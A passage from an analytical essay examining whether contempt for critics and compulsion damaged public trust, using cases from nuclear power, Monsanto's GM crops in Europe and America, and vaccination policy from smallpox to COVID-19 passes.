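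When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the scientists, many started talking about the 1957 Windscale fire, which the interviewers at first took for a change of subject. After the fire, the authorities had made farmers pour away milk for weeks and kept much of the story secret, and the farmers used this to judge how far to believe the same institutions now. The farmers had also asked the agriculture ministry for measurements of the fells from before the Chernobyl accident. The ministry sent them data from after the accident, and then data from the coast.

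Yet the farmers had not protested in 1957, had mostly stayed out of the Windscale inquiry and had refused to voice their suspicions to reporters. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, which employed about 5,000 people. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," one said. Wynne thought an attitude survey would have recorded such people as "don't knows". An industry that takes silence for consent may therefore overestimate how much people trust it.

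The scientists ignored what the farmers knew, which the farmers felt as contempt, but they never called the farmers phobic. Wynne names the scientists' arrogance and their failure to admit the mistake as a major cause of lost trust, but two badly wrong forecasts and the farmers' financial losses would have damaged trust even if officials had been polite. Wynne had also been an objector himself. The study is strongest on how people came to distrust institutions, and it gives no evidence that the distrust harmed the nuclear industry at the time.

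### Radiophobia after Chernobyl

The Soviet specialists L. A. Ilyin and O. A. Pavlovsky introduced the medical term "radiation phobia syndrome" in a 1987 report on the accident's consequences, according to Wikipedia's article on radiophobia. Pastel (2002) wrote in *Radiophobia* that people across the former Soviet Union used the word "radiophobia" widely and pejoratively, usually with political overtones.

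Pastel, an officer at an American military institute for radiation research, explained that the diagnosis was wrong because the psychiatric criteria of the time required people with a phobia to recognise that their fear was excessive. People near Chernobyl could not know whether their fear was excessive, because they often did not know how much radiation they had received and the long-term effects of low doses were uncertain.

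The fear still did harm. Pastel cites a study of 4,742 Estonians who had helped to clean up after the accident, which found no increase in cancer but about 50% more suicides than expected. Suicide accounted for almost a fifth of the deaths. In another study, 45% of people in contaminated villages and 30% in uncontaminated ones believed that they had an illness caused by radiation. Officials who said that fear was making people ill were therefore largely right, but the distress had other causes too, including evacuation, the Soviet collapse and lasting distrust of doctors and government.

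Concealment alone could have produced the loss of trust, even if nobody had used the word "radiophobia". A CIA analysis, *The Chernobyl' Accident*, noted that Soviet citizens were still criticising their leaders for having concealed the accident more than a year afterwards. Physics World described files in the Ukrainian archives in which doctors reported widespread illness between 1986 and 1991, a subject the Soviet authorities had banned. The files don't prove that radiation caused the illness, but because they were secret, nobody outside could check. In October 1989 the Soviet government had to ask the IAEA to review the government's health assessments, as Physics Today's *International Team Examines Health in Zones Contaminated by Chernobyl* (1991) recounts. Treating people's suspicion as a symptom can only have made the distrust worse.

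Later writers have kept the word but changed whom they blame. Lindberg blames radiation protection specialists, who he says let exaggerated claims go unanswered. New Eastern Europe's *Radiophobia. Why the fallout of unscientific myths from Chernobyl still prevail* (2021) blames Soviet secrecy together with the news and entertainment industries. Both still regard the fear as the problem, but neither blames frightened people for it.

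### The safety myth in Japan

In Japan, utilities and officials reassured the public for decades that a severe accident could not happen, a belief that the Japanese came to call the "safety myth". In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliamentary investigation commission reported in 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade". The regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO had not prepared for this risk, and the regulators had not forced it to. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that nuclear power had become "immune to scrutiny by civil society".

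TEPCO gave a further reason in October 2012, admitting it had worried that stronger precautions against severe accidents would alarm the plant's neighbours and encourage the anti-nuclear movement. The Austrian experiments on mobile phone masts suggest that TEPCO may have predicted the public's reaction correctly, but TEPCO still left the plant unprotected. An industry that has promised zero risk can't easily fix a fault without admitting that its critics had a point. This is the most serious harm in the nuclear record, and treating opponents' worries as something to manage was enough to cause it, even without insults.

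Fear also did harm after the accident. The authorities evacuated 154,000 people, and about 1,600 died from the stress, according to a report quoted by Wikipedia. According to the report, the radiation was too moderate to justify forcing everyone out, and the government had "basically panicked". In the United States, DuPont said in NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011) that people's reaction was far out of proportion, and mentioned Californians who were taking potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He was right about California, which was an ocean away from the accident. But the deadliest overreaction was the evacuation, which officials ordered.

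### Why construction stalled, and why support came back

DuPont believed that fear had destroyed the American nuclear industry. The timing fits poorly with that explanation, and with the idea that insults to critics were to blame. Utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade, and orders had stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities had forecast, while building costs rose. Cheap natural gas later gave them another reason not to build. Two new reactors that a Georgia utility built at its Vogtle plant came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget.

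Opposition may have added to the cost of nuclear power, though. DuPont argued that frightened people demanded ever more safety equipment until nuclear power became unaffordable, and Greenhalgh complained that objectors at American licensing hearings caused very long delays. Even if opposition did cost the industry a great deal, that would support the claim about dismissive framing only if contempt had created or enlarged the opposition. DuPont's diagnosis was a response to fear that already existed. By his own account, an estimated 40 to 50% of Americans already feared nuclear plants by the time he took the government's money.

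Polls suggest that decades of calling critics phobic did not permanently damage the nuclear industry's legitimacy. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025), 61% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy for electricity, one point below the record set in 2010. Support had been 57% in 1994, and a majority was opposed only once, in 2016. The Pew Research Center found that support for building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to around six in ten, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In March 2026 a record 46% wanted more national emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

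This is strong evidence against a permanent loss of legitimacy. The 2010 record matters most because many of the people polled had been adults when DuPont was calling critics phobic. Public support seems to have followed the perceived need for nuclear power more closely than the way advocates talked about critics. Gallup links the 2016 low to cheap gas and the later rise partly to inflation, and technology companies now want reactors to power AI. DuPont had told Frontline that a sense of need would make the fear go away, and on that point he predicted better than his critics.

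Support that rests on need is pragmatic legitimacy, in Suchman's terms, and cheaper gas might weaken it again. A recovery after decades does not mean that the lost decades did no harm. Support also drops when people are asked about a plant nearby. In Gallup's 2026 results, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, down from 63% in 2001. Gallup also found that seven in ten Americans now oppose an AI data centre in their area.

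## Genetically modified crops: Monsanto in Europe and its critics

In 1999, European supermarkets and governments were shutting out GM crops from the American company Monsanto. That October its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that people had understandably taken Monsanto's confidence for arrogance. He came close to endorsing the claim that contempt undermines an industry's legitimacy. But Monsanto was also selling unlabelled food ingredients that mainly benefited farmers to people who had just lived through a food scandal. It met little resistance to its crops in the United States.

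### From consultation to confrontation

Monsanto began by courting its critics. New York Times reporters Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) reconstructed the company's strategy from internal documents and interviews. In 1986 its executives asked the White House to regulate GM food because they expected government rules to reassure the public. A draft plan from that October proposed that environmental and consumer groups "serve as regular advisers to Monsanto". The executives thought some public worries were reasonable, including those about allergies, unknown toxins and altering nature. But they distinguished between critics. Will Carpenter, who headed the strategy group, recalled wanting a dialogue with "the more rational environmental organizations".

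Consultation did not prevent a fight over Monsanto's first product from the programme, a hormone that made cows give more milk. The company went ahead although some executives feared a national outcry over a food that children drink. Family farmers and Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran opponent of biotechnology, campaigned against the hormone. Some supermarket chains shunned it, and several dairy states moved to ban it. Monsanto was at its most polite in these years, but that evidently could not protect a product people disliked.

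In the early 1990s Shapiro took charge of the agricultural business and dropped the slow consultation. Carpenter said Shapiro "ignored the stakeholders and almost insulted them". But Carpenter had defended the old strategy and lost, so he had reason to blame the new one. In May 1992 the US government announced that it would leave the testing of GM foods to the companies and would not require labels, on the grounds that a label might suggest a reason for concern. Several scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had wanted tests, because adding genes to a plant can accidentally produce toxins.

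Rifkin called the FDA's policy the turning point. He spread the news to small groups around the world and won support in more than 30 countries. If the FDA had required tests and labels, he said, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition". He objected to the policy itself, and could have used it just as well however politely officials had announced it.

### Soya, mad cows and a polite advertising campaign

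In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE had probably infected people. Six months later, American ships brought the first GM soya to Europe. Monsanto had engineered the plants to survive its weedkiller, Roundup, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers and processors mixed the beans with ordinary soya because keeping them apart would have cost more. Arthur (1998) explained in *Focus*, an article in the Independent, that about 60% of processed foods contained soya, so shoppers could hardly avoid the new beans and had no way of recognising them. Few people noticed the first protests. British supermarkets did not start labelling products that "might contain" GM ingredients until 1998.

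That summer Monsanto spent £1 million on conciliatory advertisements in the British press. According to *Un caso di greenwashing ormai classico*, in the Italian journal Altronovecento, they were almost entirely text and ended by inviting readers to contact the company's fiercest critics, including Greenpeace. In June Prince Charles wrote in the Telegraph that he doubted anyone had "the first idea" how to clean up if a GM crop went badly wrong. In *Counter Spun*, the columnist George Monbiot (1998) gloated that Monsanto now had the public debate it had claimed to want and did not seem to like it.

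Stan Greenberg, a pollster who had advised Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, was tracking British opinion for Monsanto, and in November 1998 somebody leaked his findings to Greenpeace. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that between October 1997 and September 1998 the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% to 51%, and the share who felt extremely negative rose from 20% to a third. *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998), from FWi, a farming publication, gave the October 1997 figure for unacceptability as 35%. Greenberg wrote that "we keep thinking that we have reached the low point", but opinion kept falling.

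The advertisements did not stop negative feelings about GM food from rising, and it is unclear whether they sped up the rise. Negative feelings about the term "genetic modification" rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, before the campaign, and then slightly faster, to 50% in September. Arthur came close to saying that the advertisements had backfired, arguing that they had drawn people's attention to GM food already on the shelves. But the faster rise could also be due to Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at a Scottish research institute, who said on television in August that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments, which the Royal Society later judged to be flawed. Because the advertisements were polite, their failure is little evidence about the effect of insulting critics.

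Greenberg had two explanations of his own. The first was BSE, which had destroyed confidence in the food chain, in scientists and in the authorities. edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* quotes him as saying that people in his focus groups became less favourable to the seed when told that British food safety agencies had approved it. The second was that Monsanto had badly mismanaged the introduction of GM food and left the supermarkets to win over their customers. Greenberg's firm interviewed managers at six large British chains. One complained that the public had been told "Here it is, lump it", and another said that even the supermarkets had no choice about what they stocked.

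Support was growing, however, among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite". The advertisements had targeted the upper end of society, so they may have worked on their intended audience. Greenberg thought Monsanto's reputation had recovered in these circles partly because of its efforts with the supermarkets.

### The prime minister's ayatollahs

Tony Blair, then prime minister, delivered the plainest insult of the British dispute when he dismissed the leading opponents as "ayatollahs". Maclean's' *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (1999) treats the remark as the evident trigger for a June 1999 newspaper article in which Prince Charles put ten unanswered questions about GM food. The prince was already a critic who had published much the same objections a year earlier, so Blair's remark affected at most the timing of the article.

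In February 1999 several newspapers campaigned against GM food. According to an analysis for the UK Parliament, they pursued controversies over Pusztai, leaked reports, the science minister Lord Sainsbury and Monsanto. In June the EU's environment ministers established an unofficial moratorium on new GM products. Large supermarket chains promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand products. Canadian farmers, who had sold the EU $425 million worth of canola seed in 1994, lost that market completely because most of their crop was GM and they didn't separate it from non-GM canola.

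### Shapiro's speech to Greenpeace

In October 1999 Shapiro addressed the Greenpeace conference in London by video link. *The Pharmageddon Riddle*, a New Yorker article (Specter, 2000), quotes him as saying that Monsanto's confidence in the technology had "widely been seen, and understandably so, as condescension or indeed arrogance". The company had thought its job was to persuade people, he said, and "too often we forgot to listen". Maclean's also quotes him as admitting, "We have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded."

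Shapiro conceded how Monsanto had come across but still told the audience that farmers could not meet the world's demand for food without biotechnology. He had also just made a substantive concession, promising in an open letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that Monsanto would not sell "Terminator" seeds, as opponents had named them (Shapiro, 1999). These were engineered to grow into plants that produce sterile seeds, so farmers who save seed from one harvest for the next would have had to buy it every year.

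Neither the apology nor the concession won over committed opponents. Peter Melchett, head of Greenpeace in Britain, offered to cooperate if Monsanto abandoned GM crops and took up organic farming. His colleague Benny Haerlin told Lambrecht, Samuel and Dine (1999) of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch much the same. In The Ecologist magazine, Paul Kingsnorth mocked the new talk of dialogue and pointed out that Monsanto was meanwhile promoting its weedkiller to Vietnamese farmers with posters and "Roundup Clubs".

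Melchett had also told Specter that Greenpeace concentrated on Monsanto because the company probably couldn't survive without GM crops, which gave campaigners an opportunity. He thought Monsanto no worse than its rival DuPont, but DuPont could survive without GM crops. Greenpeace therefore chose Monsanto for its commercial weakness, and a humbler Monsanto would have been just as vulnerable.

In a later interview, Spencer Stuart's *Seeding the Future* (2012), Shapiro wished there had been more conversation, more openness and "somewhat more humility", especially in Britain and the rest of Europe, and said that "We don't get to play it over". His testimony is better evidence of the company's manner than of the effects of that manner, since an executive may find it easier to regret his tone than his products or the eight billion dollars spent on seed companies and other businesses.

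### How the industry pictured its critics

The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro studied both camps for their book *Fighting for the Future of Food*. In a summary for their publisher, *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), they wrote that people commonly described the activists as "anti-science ideologues who don't care much about the poor". They found instead that activists had worked out their objections together over time, from personal experience, values and a political judgment about how the technology would affect society and the environment.

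Schurman and Munro say that industry scientists and managers had a "lifeworld" of their own, a local culture in which the benefits of GM crops were common sense. According to Ellen Messer's review of their book, *Fighting for the Future of Food*, the companies worried about the farmers who had to buy the seed, the regulators who had to approve it and the investors who had to pay for it, but not about shoppers. On this account, Monsanto's arrogance came from talking mostly to people who already agreed with it. Schurman and Munro say that its overselling "not only outraged the activists but played into their hands".

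Messer, who had interviewed biotechnology scientists for a decade, adds in the industry's defence that some or many of them really did hope to end hunger. Accusing them of bad faith would have been as unfair as the accusation they made against the activists.

Officials had a similar picture of the public, according to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), a study funded by the European Commission. The researchers interviewed people involved in the dispute, including officials, attended their meetings and read their documents. They also ran 55 focus group sessions with ordinary citizens in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between 1998 and 1999. They listed ten widespread beliefs about the public that the focus groups contradicted or complicated.

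Several of these beliefs match the charges of ignorance, irrationality and selfishness. Many officials thought that scientific ignorance was the main cause of opposition, that the public unreasonably demanded zero risk, that sensational media had misled it, and that European consumers were being selfish towards the world's poor. Supporters of GM crops repeatedly cited a survey question that asked whether ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. They claimed that 70% of Europeans believed this, but 35% did. Another 35% gave the right answer, and 30% said they didn't know.

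The focus group participants did know little about genetics, and admitted it. They asked instead why the crops were needed, who would benefit, who had decided, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They knew that bees fly from field to field and that people don't follow rules perfectly, and they reasoned from this and, above all, from how regulators and companies had behaved in the past. Officials tended to treat BSE as the shock that had destroyed trust, but participants saw it as typical of how institutions behave. They assumed that scientists could not foresee everything, distrusted experts who denied it, and did not ask for zero risk.

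Participants saw the advertising claim that GM crops would "feed the world" as manipulative marketing. Companies had evidently misjudged what would persuade them. Marris and colleagues argue that this sort of official misunderstanding was one of the main causes of the deadlock.

Their evidence that the misunderstanding existed is stronger than their evidence that it caused the deadlock. Participants raised similar arguments in all five countries, although only some of those countries had fierce disputes. The arguments also hardly changed during a year in which the British and French disputes grew sharply. Most participants were ambivalent rather than hostile. So the doubts existed before the disputes and did not cause them by themselves. Focus groups also can't measure how many people hold a view, and Wynne had been arguing against the ignorance explanation for more than a decade before he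 helped run these.

### What the strongest opponents know

Supporters of GM crops still accuse critics of ignorance. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Truth About Genetically Modified Food*, a historian argues that millions of people have come to believe "essentially a conspiracy theory". Psychologists have since found some support for parts of this accusation, mostly in the United States.

Fernbach and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, tested a representative sample of American adults on general science and genetics and asked how well they thought they understood GM food. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the test but believed they understood GM food better. The researchers found similar results in samples from the United States, France and Germany, and when they asked about gene therapy,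 but not when they asked about climate change.

The pattern doesn't show that ignorance causes opposition, because people who are already hostile may stop learning or give answers that fit their hostility. To address that problem, McPhetres and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, ran an experiment in which they taught students the science behind GM food over five weeks. The students became more favourable to it, more willing to eat it and less inclined to think it risky. For people like these, the deficit model works to some extent. But students in a five-week study are more patient than people reading a company's advertisement, and the most extreme opponents, who think they already understand, are the least likely to sign up for lessons.

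*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) describes a different obstacle. In its survey, 64% of Americans opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be banned whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were also more disgusted than other respondents by the idea of eating it. If they answered sincerely, a company could not win them over with safety data or by listening to them, even with the humility Shapiro showed.

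These findings make contempt for critics look more accurate than Marris and colleagues would allow, but no wiser. The focus groups mostly contained ambivalent citizens, while Fernbach and colleagues' result concerns people at the extreme end of the scale. A company that treats all its doubters like the extreme ones will misread most of them. Moral objection is not a defect either, since many people refuse to eat dogs for reasons that no safety test could change.

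Greenpeace made the opposite claim in its own briefing, *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say "No!" to Genetically Engineered Products*. The briefing accuses the industry of dismissing concerns as "emotional" and points out that Europeans' knowledge of the technology and their scepticism both rose between 1991 and 1996. But BSE and the arrival of the first products could have increased both, so this trend doesn't show that learning about the technology made people more sceptical.

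### The same company in American fields

Monsanto planted the same seeds in the United States under the same managers. Specter reported that by 1999 half of the American soya crop and more than a third of the maize were GM. The worldwide area of GM crops had grown from four million acres in 1995 to a hundred million. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compared the British and American campaigns against GM food and concluded that the British one effectively closed the market while the American one had a negligible impact.

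A lack of American critics does not explain the difference. Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, traced the movement back some thirty years and found that it began in the United States. American enthusiasm does not explain it either, at least in later years. In Scott, Inbar and Rozin's survey, absolute opponents made up 45% of the whole American sample, even though GM crops had long been ordinary there. Evidently many people can object to a product for years without doing its maker much harm.

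Several conditions turned objections to GM food into lost sales in Britain but were missing in America. An American agriculture official told British MPs that American consumers had great faith in their regulators. The United States had no BSE scandal. Most Americans also didn't know they were eating GM food, because no law required companies to label it until Vermont's took effect in 2016.

Schurman and Munro emphasise how the food business was organised, as did Schurman in an earlier article, *Fighting "frankenfoods"*. A few supermarket chains dominated British food retailing and sold much of the food under their own names, so campaigners needed to frighten only a few managers. After the chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, rivals that kept them risked losing worried customers. The American farmers and grain traders Monsanto dealt with had much less contact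 with shoppers. European pressure still had some effect in the United States. Messer notes that Monsanto gave up GM potatoes and wheat there because processors, retailers and farmers feared losing customers at home and abroad.

The comparison shows that arrogance alone was not enough to make GM crops fail. Monsanto's manner may still have contributed in Britain, where people already doubted official assurances, as most Americans did not. Ashforth and Gibbs thought this kind of difference important, and the same condescension may do much more damage to a distrusted industry than to a trusted one. Schurman and Munro thought less arrogant companies, more willing to listen and to change their products, might have fared better, but the product changes alone might have been enough.

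Europeans' attitudes to medicine support the same conclusion. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reports a November 1999 survey, found growing opposition to GM food but continuing support for medical uses of biotechnology. The economist Michael Lipton told Specter that the trouble would not have arisen if Monsanto had begun with a cholesterol-free egg. However, participants in the study by Marris and colleagues also credited medicine with better testing, clearer information and more choice for patients, which complicates that view.

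### Europe changes the law

European legislators have now agreed to loosen the rules for plants altered with newer methods, such as precise edits to a plant's own genes, but not for Monsanto's original products. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that plants altered with these newer methods fell under the strict GM law of 2001. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, after long consultation. According to the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 17 June 2026. They came into force in July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

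The regulation divides the new plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding, and they are exempt from the GM law. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and governments may ban their cultivation within their own countries. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or to make a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

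The soya that arrived in 1996 was engineered to tolerate weedkiller, and thirty years later Monsanto's best-known type of product still faces the strict rules. This loss of legitimacy has lasted longer than any in the American polls on nuclear power. Yet the majority that passed the regulation accepted plants with other traits. The Parliament's announcement, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture (2026)*, gives low-gluten wheat as an example and emphasises resistance to pests and a changing climate. Legislators seem to have responded to a new product and a new need. It is not known how much the Commission's years of consultation helped.

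Critics say the new law repeats the old mistake. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), they accused the Parliament of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector. Seed merchants will have to label bags of category 1 seed so that farmers can choose, but food made from the crop will need no label, which will leave shoppers in much the same position as when the first GM soya shipments arrived.

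## Vaccines: compulsion, blame and refusal

Governments have often fined people who refused vaccines, or kept them out of schools, workplaces and restaurants, whereas nobody fined Europeans for refusing GM food. Disputes over vaccines therefore involve force as well as contempt. Force here means any rule that penalises refusal, and contempt means describing the people who refuse as ignorant, selfish or irresponsible. A government can use either without the other. Reactance theory mainly predicts trouble from force, and the group-value model from contempt. Ministers have tended to use both together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

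### Smallpox and the conscience clause

England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for babies in 1853. In 1867 Parliament let magistrates fine the same parents repeatedly until they complied, and in 1871 it made local authorities employ officers to find families with unvaccinated children. Parents who didn't pay could have their furniture seized or go to prison. Wealthier objectors could afford the fines, so the law harmed working-class families most.

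Objectors were wrong to deny that vaccination prevented smallpox, but the procedure was unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. Vaccinators cut the baby's arm in several places, often using fluid from another baby's sore, and occasionally passed on other infections. Many doctors and newspapers nevertheless treated the objectors as ignorant fanatics.

Opposition was fiercest in Leicester, where the authorities had prosecuted thousands of parents. In March 1885 tens of thousands of people marched there against the law, and the town soon stopped enforcing it. Its health officials relied on finding cases quickly, isolating them in hospital and quarantining their contacts. Doctors had predicted a catastrophe, but the town had fewer cases in the epidemic of the early 1890s than some well-vaccinated towns. Officials still offered vaccination to hospital staff and to people who had been near a case,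 so Leicester's record does not show how a town would fare without vaccination.

In 1896 a royal commission recommended ending repeated fines. Two years later Parliament added a conscience clause, which exempted parents who could satisfy magistrates that they honestly believed vaccination would harm their child. Within months, magistrates had issued more than 200,000 certificates. Some magistrates still mocked applicants or turned them away, even though the law had softened. In 1907 Parliament replaced the hearing with a simple declaration.

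The share of babies receiving the vaccine rose for several years after the 1898 law and fell after the 1907 one. The rise is evidence against the view that only compulsion works, but the 1898 law also introduced a cleaner vaccine and home visits, and a smallpox epidemic frightened London in 1901 and 1902. The fines are enough to explain why the opposition arose. The first national league against compulsion formed around the time of the 1867 law, and Leicester's protest followed years of prosecutions. Contempt probably made a bitter dispute worse, but it isn't needed to explain the timing.

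### Whooping cough and parents who were partly right

In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary about the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough (pertussis) and tetanus. American states already required the vaccine for school. The whooping cough part, made of whole killed bacteria, often caused fever and long bouts of crying, and sometimes convulsions. The documentary also blamed it for permanent brain damage, and medical organisations attacked the programme as alarmist. Parents who believed the vaccine had injured their children founded a group called Dissatisfied Parents Together. Some of these parents said doctors had dismissed their concerns.

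The parents lobbied Congress while others sued the manufacturers. Several companies stopped making the vaccine, and officials feared a shortage. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund that compensated families without making them prove negligence, and it limited lawsuits against manufacturers. It also required doctors to report serious reactions and the government to promote safer vaccines. In the 1990s American doctors switched to a purified whooping cough vaccine, which caused fewer fevers and convulsions.

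The parents were right that the vaccine caused reactions but mostly wrong that it caused brain damage. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues reported on 14 patients whose condition had been blamed on the vaccine by their families or doctors. Eleven carried mutations in a gene linked to a severe childhood epilepsy. Fever from the vaccine may have set off their first seizure, but they would probably have developed the disease anyway.

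The parents were wrong about brain damage, but if officials had dismissed everything else they said, they would have kept a needlessly harsh vaccine. Switching to the purified vaccine didn't win over the campaigners, though, and its protection fades faster. Dissatisfied Parents Together became the National Vaccine Information Center, which still campaigns against vaccine mandates. As with Monsanto and Greenpeace, the committed opponents wanted something that a better product or a better tone could not give them.

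### Feeling judged

In 2021 most adults in rich countries accepted COVID-19 vaccines, and those who refused became a visible minority. AusDoc's *'Dingbats': Australians say what they really think about anti-vaxxers* reported on a survey of pro-vaccination Australians, whose descriptions of people who refused included "overprivileged dingbats" and "self-indulgent scum". The researchers worried that this hostility would entrench refusal.

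The closest survey test of that worry is *Jab my arm, not my morality* (Rosenfeld and Tomiyama, 2022), which questioned 832 unvaccinated adults in the United States online in June 2021. It measured "perceived moral reproach" by asking how far they agreed with four statements, such as "Vaccinated people morally judge unvaccinated people". The average score was 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the average respondent felt somewhat judged.

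People who felt more reproach were more likely to say that they would never have the vaccine, even if their doctor insisted or somebody paid them. Of 18 predictors of refusal, felt reproach was the fifth strongest, ahead of trust in scientists and of how dangerous people thought COVID-19 was for them. Doubts about the vaccine's safety predicted refusal much more strongly (standardised coefficient −0.33, against 0.12 for reproach). Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, reproach did not predict a separate measure of openness to vaccination.

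This is a correlation, as Rosenfeld and Tomiyama acknowledge, and there are good reasons to expect one even if reproach changes nobody's decision. Someone who announces that they will never have the vaccine probably hears more criticism than someone who is still undecided. One of the four statements was that vaccinated people are self-righteous, and agreeing with it reflects the respondent's dislike of them as much as their behaviour. The survey also recorded people's intentions and did not track who was later vaccinated.

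Interviews have the same problem. *If it wasn't forced upon me* reports that unvaccinated people in a Californian county described the public health messages and restrictions as discriminatory and stigmatising. One said, "If it wasn't forced upon me, I would have given it a second thought". The speaker blamed force, though the interviewees complained about both force and stigma. The speaker had also refused the vaccine and was guessing what they would have done under other rules.

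### Imagined mandates and real passes

Most experiments on compulsory vaccination have asked people to imagine a policy. In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, asked 993 Germans to imagine either a voluntary or a compulsory vaccination policy. The researchers then asked participants how frustrated, annoyed and disturbed they felt, and whether the policy restricted their freedom. Reactance, measured by these answers, averaged 3.44 out of 7 for the compulsory policy and 2.54 for the voluntary one.

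People who opposed mandates reacted much more strongly to compulsion, while supporters were more annoyed by the voluntary policy. People who felt more reactance also had weaker intentions to get a flu vaccine. Telling people why high vaccination rates mattered, for public health or for the economy, reduced opponents' anger but did not remove it.

*Reactance revisited* (Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm, 2021) reports a second pair of experiments, with a harsher scenario. One asked 973 Germans to imagine a €2,000 fine for refusing vaccination, and the other repeated the test on 1,394 Americans with a mandate that mentioned no fine. The less people wanted the vaccine beforehand, the more a mandate angered them. Angrier people were more willing to protest and to look for ways to avoid the vaccine. The scenarios contained no insults, so the anger came from compulsion alone, mostly among people who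 were already reluctant.

If people had acted on that anger, real restrictions would have reduced vaccination or left it unchanged. From spring 2021, several governments introduced passes that let people into restaurants or concerts only if they could prove vaccination, a recent negative test or recovery from infection. After President Macron announced an extended pass on 12 July 2021, French people made almost one million vaccination appointments within 24 hours, according to VoxEU.

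The sociologists Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer estimated how many doses the passes had added. For each of six countries, they used data from similar countries without a pass to estimate what would have happened otherwise. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021), vaccinations began to rise about 20 days before a pass took effect, and the increase lasted up to 40 days afterwards. People under 30 responded most. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* used a similar approach to estimate the share of the population who had a first dose by the end of 2021 because of the passes.

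| Country | Extra doses per million people around the introduction of the pass | Extra share of the population with a first dose by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 127,823 | 13.0 percentage points |
| Italy | 66,382 | 9.7 percentage points |
| Germany | No significant increase | 6.2 percentage points |
| Israel | 243,151 | Not estimated |
| Switzerland | 64,952 | Not estimated |
| Denmark | No significant increase | Not estimated |

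The two estimates for Germany differ partly because the second covers a longer period, and the German effect became clear only after the government extended the pass to workplaces in November. Denmark was short of vaccine when its pass began. Neither method can fully separate the effect of the pass from that of other events in those months, such as rising infections, but the French increase is too large for those events to explain easily.

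Throughout this research, what people say differs from what they do. In a British survey, *The potential impact of vaccine passports on inclination to accept COVID-19 vaccinations*, undecided people became less inclined to have the vaccine when asked to consider passports, though the researchers warned that nobody knew whether this would lead anyone to refuse it. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review, reports more consistently positive effects on vaccination than on intentions. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023), in *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, found little evidence that mandates, passes or payments had reduced vaccination in the population as a whole. People may be sincerely angry about a rule and still comply with it so that they can go to places such as cafés.

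Compulsion worked least well on the people with the strongest objections. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung concluded that such policies did not sway strongly hesitant people. The French health pass persuaded many young people to get vaccinated, but *COVID-19 Vaccination Rate under Different Political Incentive* reports that it failed with most of the vulnerable people who were still unvaccinated. *The French health pass holds lessons for mandatory COVID-19 vaccination* (Ward, Gauna and Peretti-Watel, 2022) reports that the pass did not reduce hesitancy. Austria went further and passed a general mandate, which ministers suspended before the fines began. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* shows that daily doses there kept falling.

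### One press conference in Denmark

The best evidence of harm to trust comes from the evening of 8 November 2021, when the Danish government announced that it was bringing back its vaccine pass. The Local reported that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen linked the rise in infections to a "small group" of unvaccinated people who were not following the guidelines. The government imposed a burden on unvaccinated people and blamed them at the same event.

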